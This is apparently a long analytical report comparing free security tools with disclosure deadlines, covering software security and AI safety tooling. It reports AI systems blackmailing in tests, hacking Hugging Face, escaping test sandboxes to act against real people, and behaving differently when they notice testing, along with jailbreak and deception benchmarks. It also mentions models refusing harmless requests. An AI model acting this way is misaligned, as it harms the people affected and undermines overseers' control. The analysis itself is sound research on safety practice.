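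Developers may also have commercial reasons to hide safety methods. A developer known as the only safe one could attract corporate customers, and would be ahead if governments tightened the rules. It might also hide a method that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Self-driving car companies seem to have similar motives. People interviewed for a 2025 study described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that these companies were reluctant to share.

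There is also a commercial argument for sharing safety research. If one company's model can't do a task, a competitor can win the customer by showing that its own model can. But serious safety failures are rare, so a competitor can't easily show that its model is less likely to have one. A customer whose AI system blackmails someone may stop using AI, which would hurt every AI company, so each company gains by helping the others avoid failures. On this view, companies should share safety research more readily than capability research.

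The argument works best for rare and dramatic failures, and badly for faults that customers can see, such as a model refusing harmless requests, because a company that fixes those can win business from competitors. Sharing also doesn't protect a company from embarrassment. When Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles criticised Claude, according to a reader who commented on the post.

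Publication records partly support both sides. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, it classed 16% of the companies' papers as safety and reliability research, compared with 12% of the universities'. So companies publish a good deal of safety work, and Anthropic has also donated a testing tool, Petri. But the number of papers appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

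Companies published most on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and little on what happens once people use them. 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at universities. Six company papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none examined whether users become addicted. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid results that could harm sales or be used against them in court, but they can't tell from their data whether companies kept such research private or never did it.

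Prior art can stop a company from owning a published method, but it doesn't help much if the main obstacle is secrecy, because patent law can't make a company reveal an unpublished method. Open release could even make secrecy safer. According to Henkel and Pangerl, the danger of keeping an invention secret is that somebody else will patent it. The more a public institute publishes in the same area, the harder such a patent is to get, so a developer can keep its own improvements private with less risk of losing the right to use them.

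Publishing a method as prior art also doesn't give developers a reason to use it. Merck and the consortium's members already wanted gene data for their own products, so removing the threat of licence fees was enough for them to use it. Developer C wouldn't adopt even a free safety test, and making the test impossible to patent wouldn't give it any more reason to.

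## Did free security tools and public disclosure make software companies fix their products?

Software companies have often been in Developer C's position on security. A flaw in a program mostly hurts its users, while the company that wrote it pays for the repair. Outsiders have tried to change this by giving companies free tools and services, which lower the cost of security (*c*), and by exposing flaws in their products, which raises the benefit of fixing them (*b*).

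### When a flaw becomes public

A researcher who finds a security flaw can publish it immediately, or tell only the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software) and keep quiet until the vendor releases a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. Immediate publication warns customers but also shows criminals where to attack, so much of the case for it depends on whether it makes vendors act faster.

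*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The study combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, with records from the security website SecurityFocus.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports that disclosure makes a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if vendors patched 2% of the remaining flaws each day while the flaws were secret, they would patch almost 5% a day after disclosure. Half of the flaws would then have a patch within about 14 days instead of 34.

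Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't disclosed. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may reflect CERT/CC's closer contact with vendors and the value of its analysis, so publicity may not have been the only reason vendors acted.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed these data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. This may be because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. But after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

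However, the author seems to have read the first model backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means a faster patch, and the coefficients for private reporting are positive on average. On that reading, vendors patched privately reported flaws of average severity at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003, so publicity would have sped up patching only in 2003. The model fits the data poorly, as the author admits, and Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second dataset, so their finding is still the better supported of the two. But the exact size of the effect they found probably depends a lot on how the model handles the difference between published and privately reported flaws.

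### A deadline of 90 days

Google's Project Zero has looked for serious flaws in widely used software since 2014. The team reports each flaw privately to the vendor and warns that it will publish the details in 90 days, a compromise between secrecy and instant disclosure. If the vendor releases a patch in time, its customers aren't exposed to a public flaw that has no patch.

For more than a decade before that, the team's members had let vendors decide when to publish. Project Zero (2019), in a policy guide last updated in July 2025, recalls that vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. After it introduced the deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over a seven-year period, and another released security updates twice as often.

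In February 2015, Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 flaws, 85% of them within 90 days. For the 73 flaws that vendors had both received and fixed since 1 October 2014, the figure was 95%. Both percentages leave out flaws that were still unfixed. The second also covers only about four and a half months, so it couldn't include a flaw that took six months to fix.

The longer record is more convincing. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Since February 2015 it has allowed up to 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready. Vendors fixed 96.9% of the 1,927 flaws since then, 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time.

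The average time to fix a flaw has varied much more. The first three rows of the table come from Schoen's (2022) analysis of the team's records. The other averages come from the individual fix times in two public lists of flaws Project Zero has reported, *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency*.

| When Project Zero reported the flaws | Flaws resolved | Average days |
|---|---|---|
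| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
| January to October 2026 | 57 | 48 |

The 2026 average will probably rise, because the slowest repairs aren't finished yet. The basic deadline was 90 days throughout, so it can't explain the changes from year to year. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the figures depend on which products the researchers examine. For example, three flaws in BigWave, Google's own video-decoding component, took about 200 days each to fix and added about 10 days to the 2025 average.

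The fix times for Windows are better evidence that vendors work to the deadline. Microsoft took between 75 and 103 days to fix each of the 12 Windows flaws that Project Zero reported from July to December 2025. A dozen different repairs would be unlikely to all take about three months without a deadline. A deadline can also slow a company down, because a vendor with 90 days may see no reason to finish in 30. Microsoft has sometimes been faster, fixing two Windows flaws in 8 and 19 days in 2026.

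Vendors may also hurry these repairs at the expense of others. Schoen suspects that Project Zero's reports get faster treatment than most, partly because of the threat of publication, and the team acknowledges in its guide that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. If so, the figures overstate how much security has improved, because engineers rushing to meet Google's deadline are putting off flaws that others reported, which may be more dangerous.

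### Earlier warnings and shorter deadlines

In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while still keeping the technical details secret. Willis (2025) explains that Project Zero wanted to reduce a delay between companies. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers, and phone makers that see an early notice know to ask for the fix.

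Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the extra pressure the change put on vendors but pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in its competitors' products. The published lists give some reassurance because they include Google's own products. On 3 November 2026, six flaws were past the deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. The lists also show that a deadline doesn't always work, even on Google, which funds Project Zero.

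On 13 November 2026 Project Zero made its disclosure policy much stricter. Previously, a vendor that patched a flaw in time had another 30 days to get the patch to its users before the team published the details. The team now publishes them 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributes the change to AI. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it used to. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

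Vendors objected that very short deadlines would make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones. They also warned that companies might stop trying if they had no chance of meeting a deadline. Project Zero is shortening its deadlines in stages partly for these reasons.

### Tools that help both sides

Publishing a tool that finds or exploits many flaws puts pressure on everyone who uses vulnerable software, while publishing a single flaw puts pressure on one vendor. People have argued about such tools since at least 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for known weaknesses. It could help intruders as well as administrators find holes in a network. Critics compared releasing it to handing out weapons. Its defenders replied that skilled intruders already had such tools and that most administrators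 didn't.

In 2003, H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system. A working exploit is harder for a vendor to dismiss as theoretical than a written report, because anyone can watch the attack succeed. Security teams use Metasploit to test their defences, and criminals have used it to attack.

The evidence on published exploits is less favourable than that on deadlines. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies also took longer to deal with these flaws, even after a patch was available, so the published code doesn't seem to have created urgency.

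That study is mostly about the companies that install patches, not the vendors that write them, so it doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues. The head start may also be smaller than it looks, because published code helps antivirus companies recognise an attack, and some attacks may have been happening earlier without anyone noticing. Only 6% of the exploits appeared at more than 1% of organisations.

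Project Zero has argued that its disclosures hardly help attackers in the short term. It usually publishes only one of the several flaws that a real attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to find the rest could usually have built the attack without its help. This argument depends on attacks being hard to build. If language models keep making them easier to build, publishing an unpatched flaw will do more harm, although keeping it secret will also protect users less.

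The same question applies to AI safety tests. A free set of prompts that get past a model's safeguards shows the developer what to fix, but anyone can use the prompts until the developer fixes the safeguards.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

Let's Encrypt is probably the best-known case of a security product becoming free. A website needs a certificate, which proves its identity to browsers, before it can encrypt its traffic. Sellers used to charge from about ten to several hundred dollars a year for a certificate, and someone usually had to install and renew each one by hand. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped found, began giving certificates away and automating the work.

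When Let's Encrypt opened, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Let's Encrypt reports that this share rose to 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020. By then the service covered about 192 million websites and had an annual budget of about $3.35 million.

But Google was also pushing websites to encrypt. It had slightly favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014. In January 2017 its Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it began labelling all unencrypted pages this way. Page-load figures also give most weight to very popular sites, whose owners could easily afford a certificate. Those owners are like Developer A, and many would have encrypted their sites anyway.

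The free service made more difference to small sites. WordPress.com, which hosts blogs and other websites, began encrypting sites on its own web addresses in 2014. But more than a million of its customers used their own addresses, each of which needed its own certificate. WordPress.com extended encryption to them in April 2016, using Let's Encrypt. At ten dollars each, the certificates would have cost over $10 million a year, so free certificates probably changed the company's decision.

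Free certificates also let browser makers demand encryption from everyone. A warning on every unencrypted page would have been hard to defend if the owner of a small club's website had to pay to remove it. The warnings in turn gave site owners who had never thought about encryption a reason to get a certificate.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection is still working, a visitor's computer can send a short message and state its length, and OpenSSL on the website's server sends the message back. In versions released from March 2012, OpenSSL didn't check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was nearby in the server's memory, which could include passwords and the keys that protected the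 whole site.

The flaw became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. Journalists then discovered how little money OpenSSL had. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that supported it, wrote that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. OpenSSL also earned some money from contract work, but it had only one full-time developer. Some of the world's richest companies relied on the software but had paid almost nothing towards it.

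Companies were free-riding on OpenSSL, because any company that paid to make it safer would also have been paying for everyone else. They could afford to pay, and within three weeks of the disclosure a dozen of them, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, agreed to put at least $100,000 a year each for three years into a Linux Foundation fund for neglected software. OpenSSL used some of the money to hire full-time developers.

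Heartbleed therefore supports the equilibrium argument's claim that visible failures lead companies to spend more on safety. It also shows the danger of waiting for such a failure, since websites had already been exposed for two years. For funders of free tools, the lesson is that the companies that depend on a tool may not pay for its upkeep.

Heartbleed also led to an experiment on whether telling people about a flaw gets them to fix it. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2014) found servers that were still vulnerable about three weeks after the disclosure and emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half of them. About 40% of that group patched their servers within about eight days, compared with about 27% of the rest. The emails were free and contained no threat. Some people fail to fix a flaw because they don't know they have it, and free information is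 enough for them. But most of the operators who got an email still hadn't patched by the end of those eight days.

### A free tool with a deadline

In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, partly because of Heartbleed. The service tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs until one causes a crash. Google provides the computers and software for free. By May 2025, according to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues examined 23,907 of the bugs in 2021 and found that developers often fixed them quickly.

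Volunteers who maintain a program that millions of people use can rarely afford thousands of hours of computing, so most of this testing probably wouldn't have happened without Google. They are like Developer B, who wants to test but can't justify the price.

Google also offered projects between $1,000 and $20,000 to connect their software to the free service, and it publishes each bug after 90 days even if nobody has fixed it. The 13,000 repairs are therefore the combined result of the free tool, the payments and the deadline, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

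### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In 2026 companies began to pool free security tools for AI in a similar way. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading closed AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work. So the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run itself.

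Within about a week the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Most of their contributions are meant to control AI agents or test AI systems:

- Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and three other projects.
- Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, and a toolkit for building agents.
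- Okta contributed code that gives agents identities, so that other systems can tell which agent is making a request.
- Palo Alto Networks contributed two tools, Agent Guard and Agent Watch.
- Red Hat contributed asago, which turns written policies into controls on running systems.
- Uber contributed a system for detecting and responding to threats from agents.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also lists Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for storing model weights so that opening the file can't run hidden code.

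PyRIT, Cedar and Safetensors were all free before the alliance existed, so its launch added publicity and perhaps better coordination, but not the tools themselves. The members' motives also resemble Merck's when it paid for public gene data. Nvidia, for example, sells chips and gains if more companies feel safe running AI agents on them. The Open Secure AI Alliance's own *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that open models extend competition beyond model developers to chips, applications and services.

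Nvidia's control of the project was an early concern because competitors might not want to contribute code to it. Nvidia moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation in September 2026, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026) expects the move to make contributing easier (*NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*).

As of early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. They can still use the open tools, so the tools may still affect them. But the companies whose models had just escaped from tests weren't among those promising to share their defences.

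The alliance has also proposed a system called SAFE for reporting incidents and near misses that involve AI agents. Companies would submit details confidentially, and the alliance would analyse them, warn affected parties and recommend ways to prevent recurring failures. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but it also removes the pressure of publicity. In that respect, SAFE looks more like the private reporting that Project Zero gave up than like Project Zero's disclosure deadlines.

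### The gift or the deadline?

Disclosure deadlines seem to have changed large vendors more than free tools did. These vendors could already afford to find and fix flaws, but by Project Zero's account they often took more than six months to do so until somebody threatened to publish the details. Free tools were more useful to people who wanted better security but lacked the money or time, such as volunteer programmers and the owners of small websites.

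The delay between writing a fix and releasing it helps explain the difference. Schoen followed 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects. Developers took an average of 9 days to write a fix and make it public, then another 37 days to release it to users. A free tool can help find the flaw and write the fix, but the company decides when to release an update, and a deadline puts pressure on that decision too.

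Nobody has run an experiment that randomly assigned some vendors a free tool and others a deadline, and most of the figures on deadlines come from the team that sets them. The two best-known free tools also came with pressure, from browser warnings in one case and public disclosure in the other.

Leading AI developers are much more like Microsoft than like a volunteer project, so free tools alone may not change them much. But copying Project Zero's deadlines would be harder in AI. Project Zero's researchers can buy a phone and examine its software without permission, while a closed AI model runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer can refuse access. Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model to remove one dangerous behaviour may take longer and may not fully work. Public rankings of AI models already put some pressure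 on developers, but a low score doesn't identify a fault to repair or set a deadline for repairing it.

An institute that releases a free test could still use it to give developers a deadline for fixing the faults it finds. It could run the test on every new model it can get access to, send the developer the failures privately, and publish them after 90 days. It would have to leave out details that could help someone cause serious harm, and expect developers to fix the published faults before others.

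## Which safety tools have AI developers been given, and do they use them?

AI developers can use free safety tools without telling anyone, so the best public evidence of use is what they write in their own safety policies or in the system cards (also called model cards) they publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. A toolmaker's claim that companies use its tool is weaker evidence, especially if it names no companies, and hearsay is weaker still. By this standard, several leading developers use outsiders' tests, but there is much less evidence that they use outsiders' software for running tests or looking inside models.

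### Inspect and its library of tests

Inspect, which the UK government pays for, organises each test as a task with three parts. A dataset pairs prompts with correct answers or grading guidance, solvers put the prompts to the model, and scorers mark the results. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, includes a test of whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The solvers tell the model to reason step by step, collect its answer, then ask it to criticise that answer. The scorer uses a language model to check whether the final answer means "pantry". A tester can run the same task on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI by changing the model's name in one command.

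Harder tests let the model write and run code. Inspect can run that code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from everything else. Even specialists find this isolation hard to get right. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since made its test environment more secure.

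The Engineering Playbook, which AISI published in June 2026, explains how to write tests, match the level of isolation to the danger, control and audit calls to model providers, build a platform for researchers, and host the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. It links to code where AISI has released any.

Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests, has grown from a few examples into more than 120 evaluations, divided into more than 200 tasks, according to its *About the Register*. Many of the evaluations began as research code that nobody was maintaining. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library, according to the project page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

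AISI set up the library with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and in January 2025 began paying Arcadia to manage it. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for donations, reports that in autumn 2025 Arcadia asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It also reports that staff at AISI and its US counterpart had been complaining that some tests crashed and others failed unnoticed, so they had to check each test themselves before trusting it. Donors gave the $50,000 that Arcadia asked for.

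Three months of proper upkeep for Inspect Evals cost about £90,000, a tiny fraction of what developers spend on a single model, yet the funders mentioned in the appeal include no AI developers. OpenSSL also lacked funding from companies before Heartbleed, but those companies definitely depended on the software. AI developers may not depend on Inspect Evals, since the users Manifund lists are mostly government institutes and independent evaluators.

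The same is true of Inspect itself. AISI names Apollo Research and METR as users, but both test other people's models. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director reports that "governments, companies, and academics" use the institute's tools, but doesn't name the companies or say whether any of them trains advanced models (Beaumont, 2025). Developers may well use Inspect more than this evidence suggests.

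### Petri, a tool from a developer

The evidence of an indirect link is better. UK AISI lists Petri, a safety tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, among the frameworks that extend Inspect, the government's free tool. So at least one leading developer has built on Inspect to make a safety tool of its own.

Petri automates a kind of test that researchers used to put together by hand. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will hide its own mistakes. The tester writes a short "seed instruction" to that effect, and three models do the rest:

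- The auditor invents a situation, perhaps an office where the model has deleted a client's file. It plays the people involved and makes up the results of any software the tested model tries to use. If a conversation leads nowhere, it can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
- The target is the model under test.
- The judge reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

The second version came with 181 seed instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). A new user can therefore start without writing their own instructions.

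Anthropic made Petri and reports using it as part of the alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company had already used similar auditing agents on Claude 4 before Petri was public, so the release can't have persuaded it to do this kind of testing.

The release did help others. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that researchers also used it in an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. One of Anthropic's 2026 system cards has a section headed "External comparisons using Petri". A competitor can therefore end up with a Petri score even if it has never installed the software.

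In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Anthropic said people were more likely to accept the results as neutral if no AI lab controlled the tool. A competitor might reasonably have been reluctant to publish scores from a test that Anthropic could change at any time. The handover removes that reason to avoid Petri, but AISI was the only outside user Anthropic named in its announcement.

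The third version, released at the same time, has an add-on called Dish that gives the model being tested the same instructions and software it would have in real use, because models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

### Tools for looking inside a model

TransformerLens is free software that lets researchers read or change the numbers inside a language model at each step of its computation. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then on "The Colosseum is in", copying the numbers from one part of the model in the first run into the same part in the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part probably carries information about which building the sentence mentions.

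Neel Nanda started the project in 2022, after leaving Anthropic and finding the public tools frustrating. He took some of its design from Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own staff. Like Developer A, Anthropic already had its own version when the free one appeared.

The largest open models need more computing power than most universities have, so the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts such models on shared machines. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the project, which Northeastern University leads. A researcher sends in a short program listing which of a model's internal numbers to read or change, and gets the results back.

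Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is closer to a finished product. It is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers down into "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to text about cooking and another to flattery. Google DeepMind built the autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and training them took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The company later released a second collection for Gemma 3.

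Probably none of these tools saves a rival developer much money. A company can already inspect its own closed model on its own machines, so it doesn't need a public service that hosts open models. Gemma Scope's autoencoders work only on the Gemma models they were trained for, so a rival would have to pay to train new ones for its own model. TransformerLens is more portable, but a developer would have to adapt it to its own model designs and to models that run across many chips.

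Developers are more likely to benefit from the methods and from the people who learn them. A student who learns interpretability on Gemma may later work on it at OpenAI, and Arora and colleagues found that companies do more research when trained graduates are plentiful. Whether the same knowledge also helps developers build more capable models is a separate question.

### Tests of dangerous knowledge and harmful requests

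WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the company Scale AI led its development in 2024. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but the makers removed the most sensitive material, which is why they call it a proxy. A high score suggests that a model contains too much of this knowledge, and random guessing would score 25%. The release also included a method for removing such knowledge from a model, using WMDP to measure how well the removal worked.

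HarmBench, which the Center for AI Safety and university researchers published the same year, measures whether a model complies with harmful requests instead of what it knows. It has 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, such as writing a particular kind of malicious software. An attack program turns each description into a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. The model answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer does what the description says. The share of answers that do is the attack's success rate. Both tests are free for companies to use.

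*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 openly available safety datasets and found that 15 prohibited commercial use. Another 15 had no licence, which would probably concern a company's lawyers just as much. Most of the rest had permissive terms. Companies helped to make 75 of the datasets, and 30 came from industry teams alone, so private developers and their researchers supply safety datasets as well as receive them.

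Of the 144 datasets, 112 were only for testing models, and six consisted of examples of good behaviour for training them. Röttger and colleagues therefore found very little finished safety work that a company could put straight into a model in place of its own. In Tsoy's formula, giving companies finished work of this kind has no effect.

A safety test can still help developers fix a model if someone uses it to measure whether the fixes work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each on a smaller model for about 30 minutes and used public tests to see what worked. Their best methods beat those of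 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The models also improved on a test the agents hadn't trained against and in Petri audits.

The work shows how a free test could become more useful as AI does more of the research. Without a public measure of deception, somebody would have had to build one before the agents could start. The work was done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it isn't evidence about how Anthropic trains Claude.

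### How many published tests do developers use?

Röttger and colleagues also checked which datasets developers had reported using. They took the top 50 entries on a popular ranking of language models in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and read what each company had published about them. Only 14 of the 144 datasets appeared in these publications, and six of those appeared just once. An earlier version of the review had found 12 out of 102.

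| What the developer reported at release | Model releases |
|---|---|
| Results on at least one open safety dataset | 13 |
| Results on private safety datasets only | 3 |
| No safety test results | 13 |

These figures slightly understate developers' interest. The review included datasets published up to December 2024, months after the newest model, so developers could not have used the latest datasets. It also counted GPT-4o as having no results, but OpenAI published a system card for that model in August 2024, just after the cut-off.

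Still, developers mostly chose old tests. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in six. The five most popular datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review were newer. Of the 16 releases with any safety results, 11 used private data that outsiders couldn't examine.

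Later surveys don't update this count. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety tests and classes only a small number as popular, but this doesn't show whether developers run them. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used citations by other researchers as a proxy for adoption. They studied 31 tests for jailbreaks, hidden malicious instructions and made-up facts, and spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. Only 39% of the code repositories worked without changes, and only 16% had flawless installation instructions.

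Tests with code that ran immediately had more citations, as did those by prominent authors. Code quality otherwise made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, and well-known researchers may attract more readers anyway. But it fits the idea that the work needed to adopt a free tool, *c*′, matters. An engineer may have to spend days repairing a free test, and Inspect Evals can save that time by repairing the test once for everybody.

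Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who make safety tests (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). One had put a test online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether any developer had adopted it. Those working in industry said their own companies based safety decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), not on published tests. One thought that companies often publicise safety tests as part of a PR campaign.

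Five interviews are too few to show what the industry does, and the interviewees mostly worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Companies may rely more on published tests for weapons or hacking, where fewer companies have experts on staff.

### What the developers themselves report

xAI gives the most detailed evidence of a developer using outside tests. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its safety policy, names WMDP and three other tests of dangerous abilities: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It also names MASK, a test of honesty that first asks a model a question neutrally and then puts it under pressure to lie.

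xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports the results for a model released in August 2026. Without its usual safeguards, Grok 4.6 answered 90.0% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, 85.3% of the chemistry questions and 90.1% of those on computer security. xAI concluded that the model's dangerous knowledge was still below the thresholds in its policy.

About half of the roughly 20 safety tests in that card come from outside xAI. Most of those measure what the model knows or can do, while xAI wrote most of the tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. This division makes sense because facts about viruses are the same for every developer, but each company has its own rules about what its model should refuse. A published list of forbidden requests can also end up in a model's training data.

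Developers can also stop using a test. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) both report results from AgentHarm and AgentDojo, which test AI agents. AISI helped create AgentHarm, so a government's free test did reach a developer. But neither test is among the public benchmarks in the Grok 4.6 card, published four months after the Grok 4.20 card.

For the other leading developers, the evidence is patchier and some of it is old.

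| Developer | Outside or public tools | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Petri, which it made; an external test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions | Its own announcement and system cards, 2025–26 |
| xAI | WMDP, VCT, MASK, AgentHarm and others | Its safety policy and model cards, 2025–26 |
| OpenAI | StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | System card for its o1 model, 2024 |
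| DeepSeek | HarmBench and five other public safety tests | Its paper on the R1 model in *Nature*, 2025 |
| Google | Seven open safety datasets, for Gemma 2 | Röttger and colleagues, 2024 |
| Meta | None for Llama 3, which it tested on private data | Röttger and colleagues, 2024 |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an external test alongside the company's own behavioural audit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did better on the external test than any of its earlier models.

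OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) helps explain why published tests play a limited part at the largest companies. OpenAI describes three kinds of measurement, and only one consists of fixed tests, which a charity can write and give to OpenAI. The second is monitoring, during training and when people use the model, which requires data that no outsider has, such as records of how OpenAI's own staff use its models. The third is adversarial auditing, in which testers search for hidden problems, and a tool like Petri could help with this.

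### Do small safety teams rely on free tools more?

A developer with few safety staff should gain most from a free test, because it has nobody to write one. xAI and DeepSeek seem to fit this pattern, as both have reported results on many public tests. Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, which are much larger, also fit it, because in 2024 they reported only private safety data for Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2.

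xAI may be a special case, though. When it launched in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, and Hendrycks is a co-author of WMDP, VCT and MASK. The company may have chosen those tests because it knew the person behind them, and another small team might never have heard of them. Google also spoils the pattern, since it had plenty of safety researchers and still used seven open datasets for Gemma 2.

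The strongest evidence against the idea comes from Mistral, Cohere, Reka and 01.AI, all far smaller than Google. Röttger and colleagues examined model releases from all four companies, and the release publications didn't mention safety at all, even though TruthfulQA and BBQ had been free for two years or more. The companies might have tested privately. But if they didn't, they were like Developer C, and price didn't stop them from testing.

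A small team that already wants to test its models probably relies more on free tools than a large one, but being small doesn't make a company want to test its models.

### Promptfoo joins OpenAI

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing applications that companies build on language models. A bank with a customer-service chatbot can use it to send the chatbot many hostile prompts and see whether any makes it reveal another customer's details. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Ian Webster began writing it in his spare time. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024 with venture capital funding.

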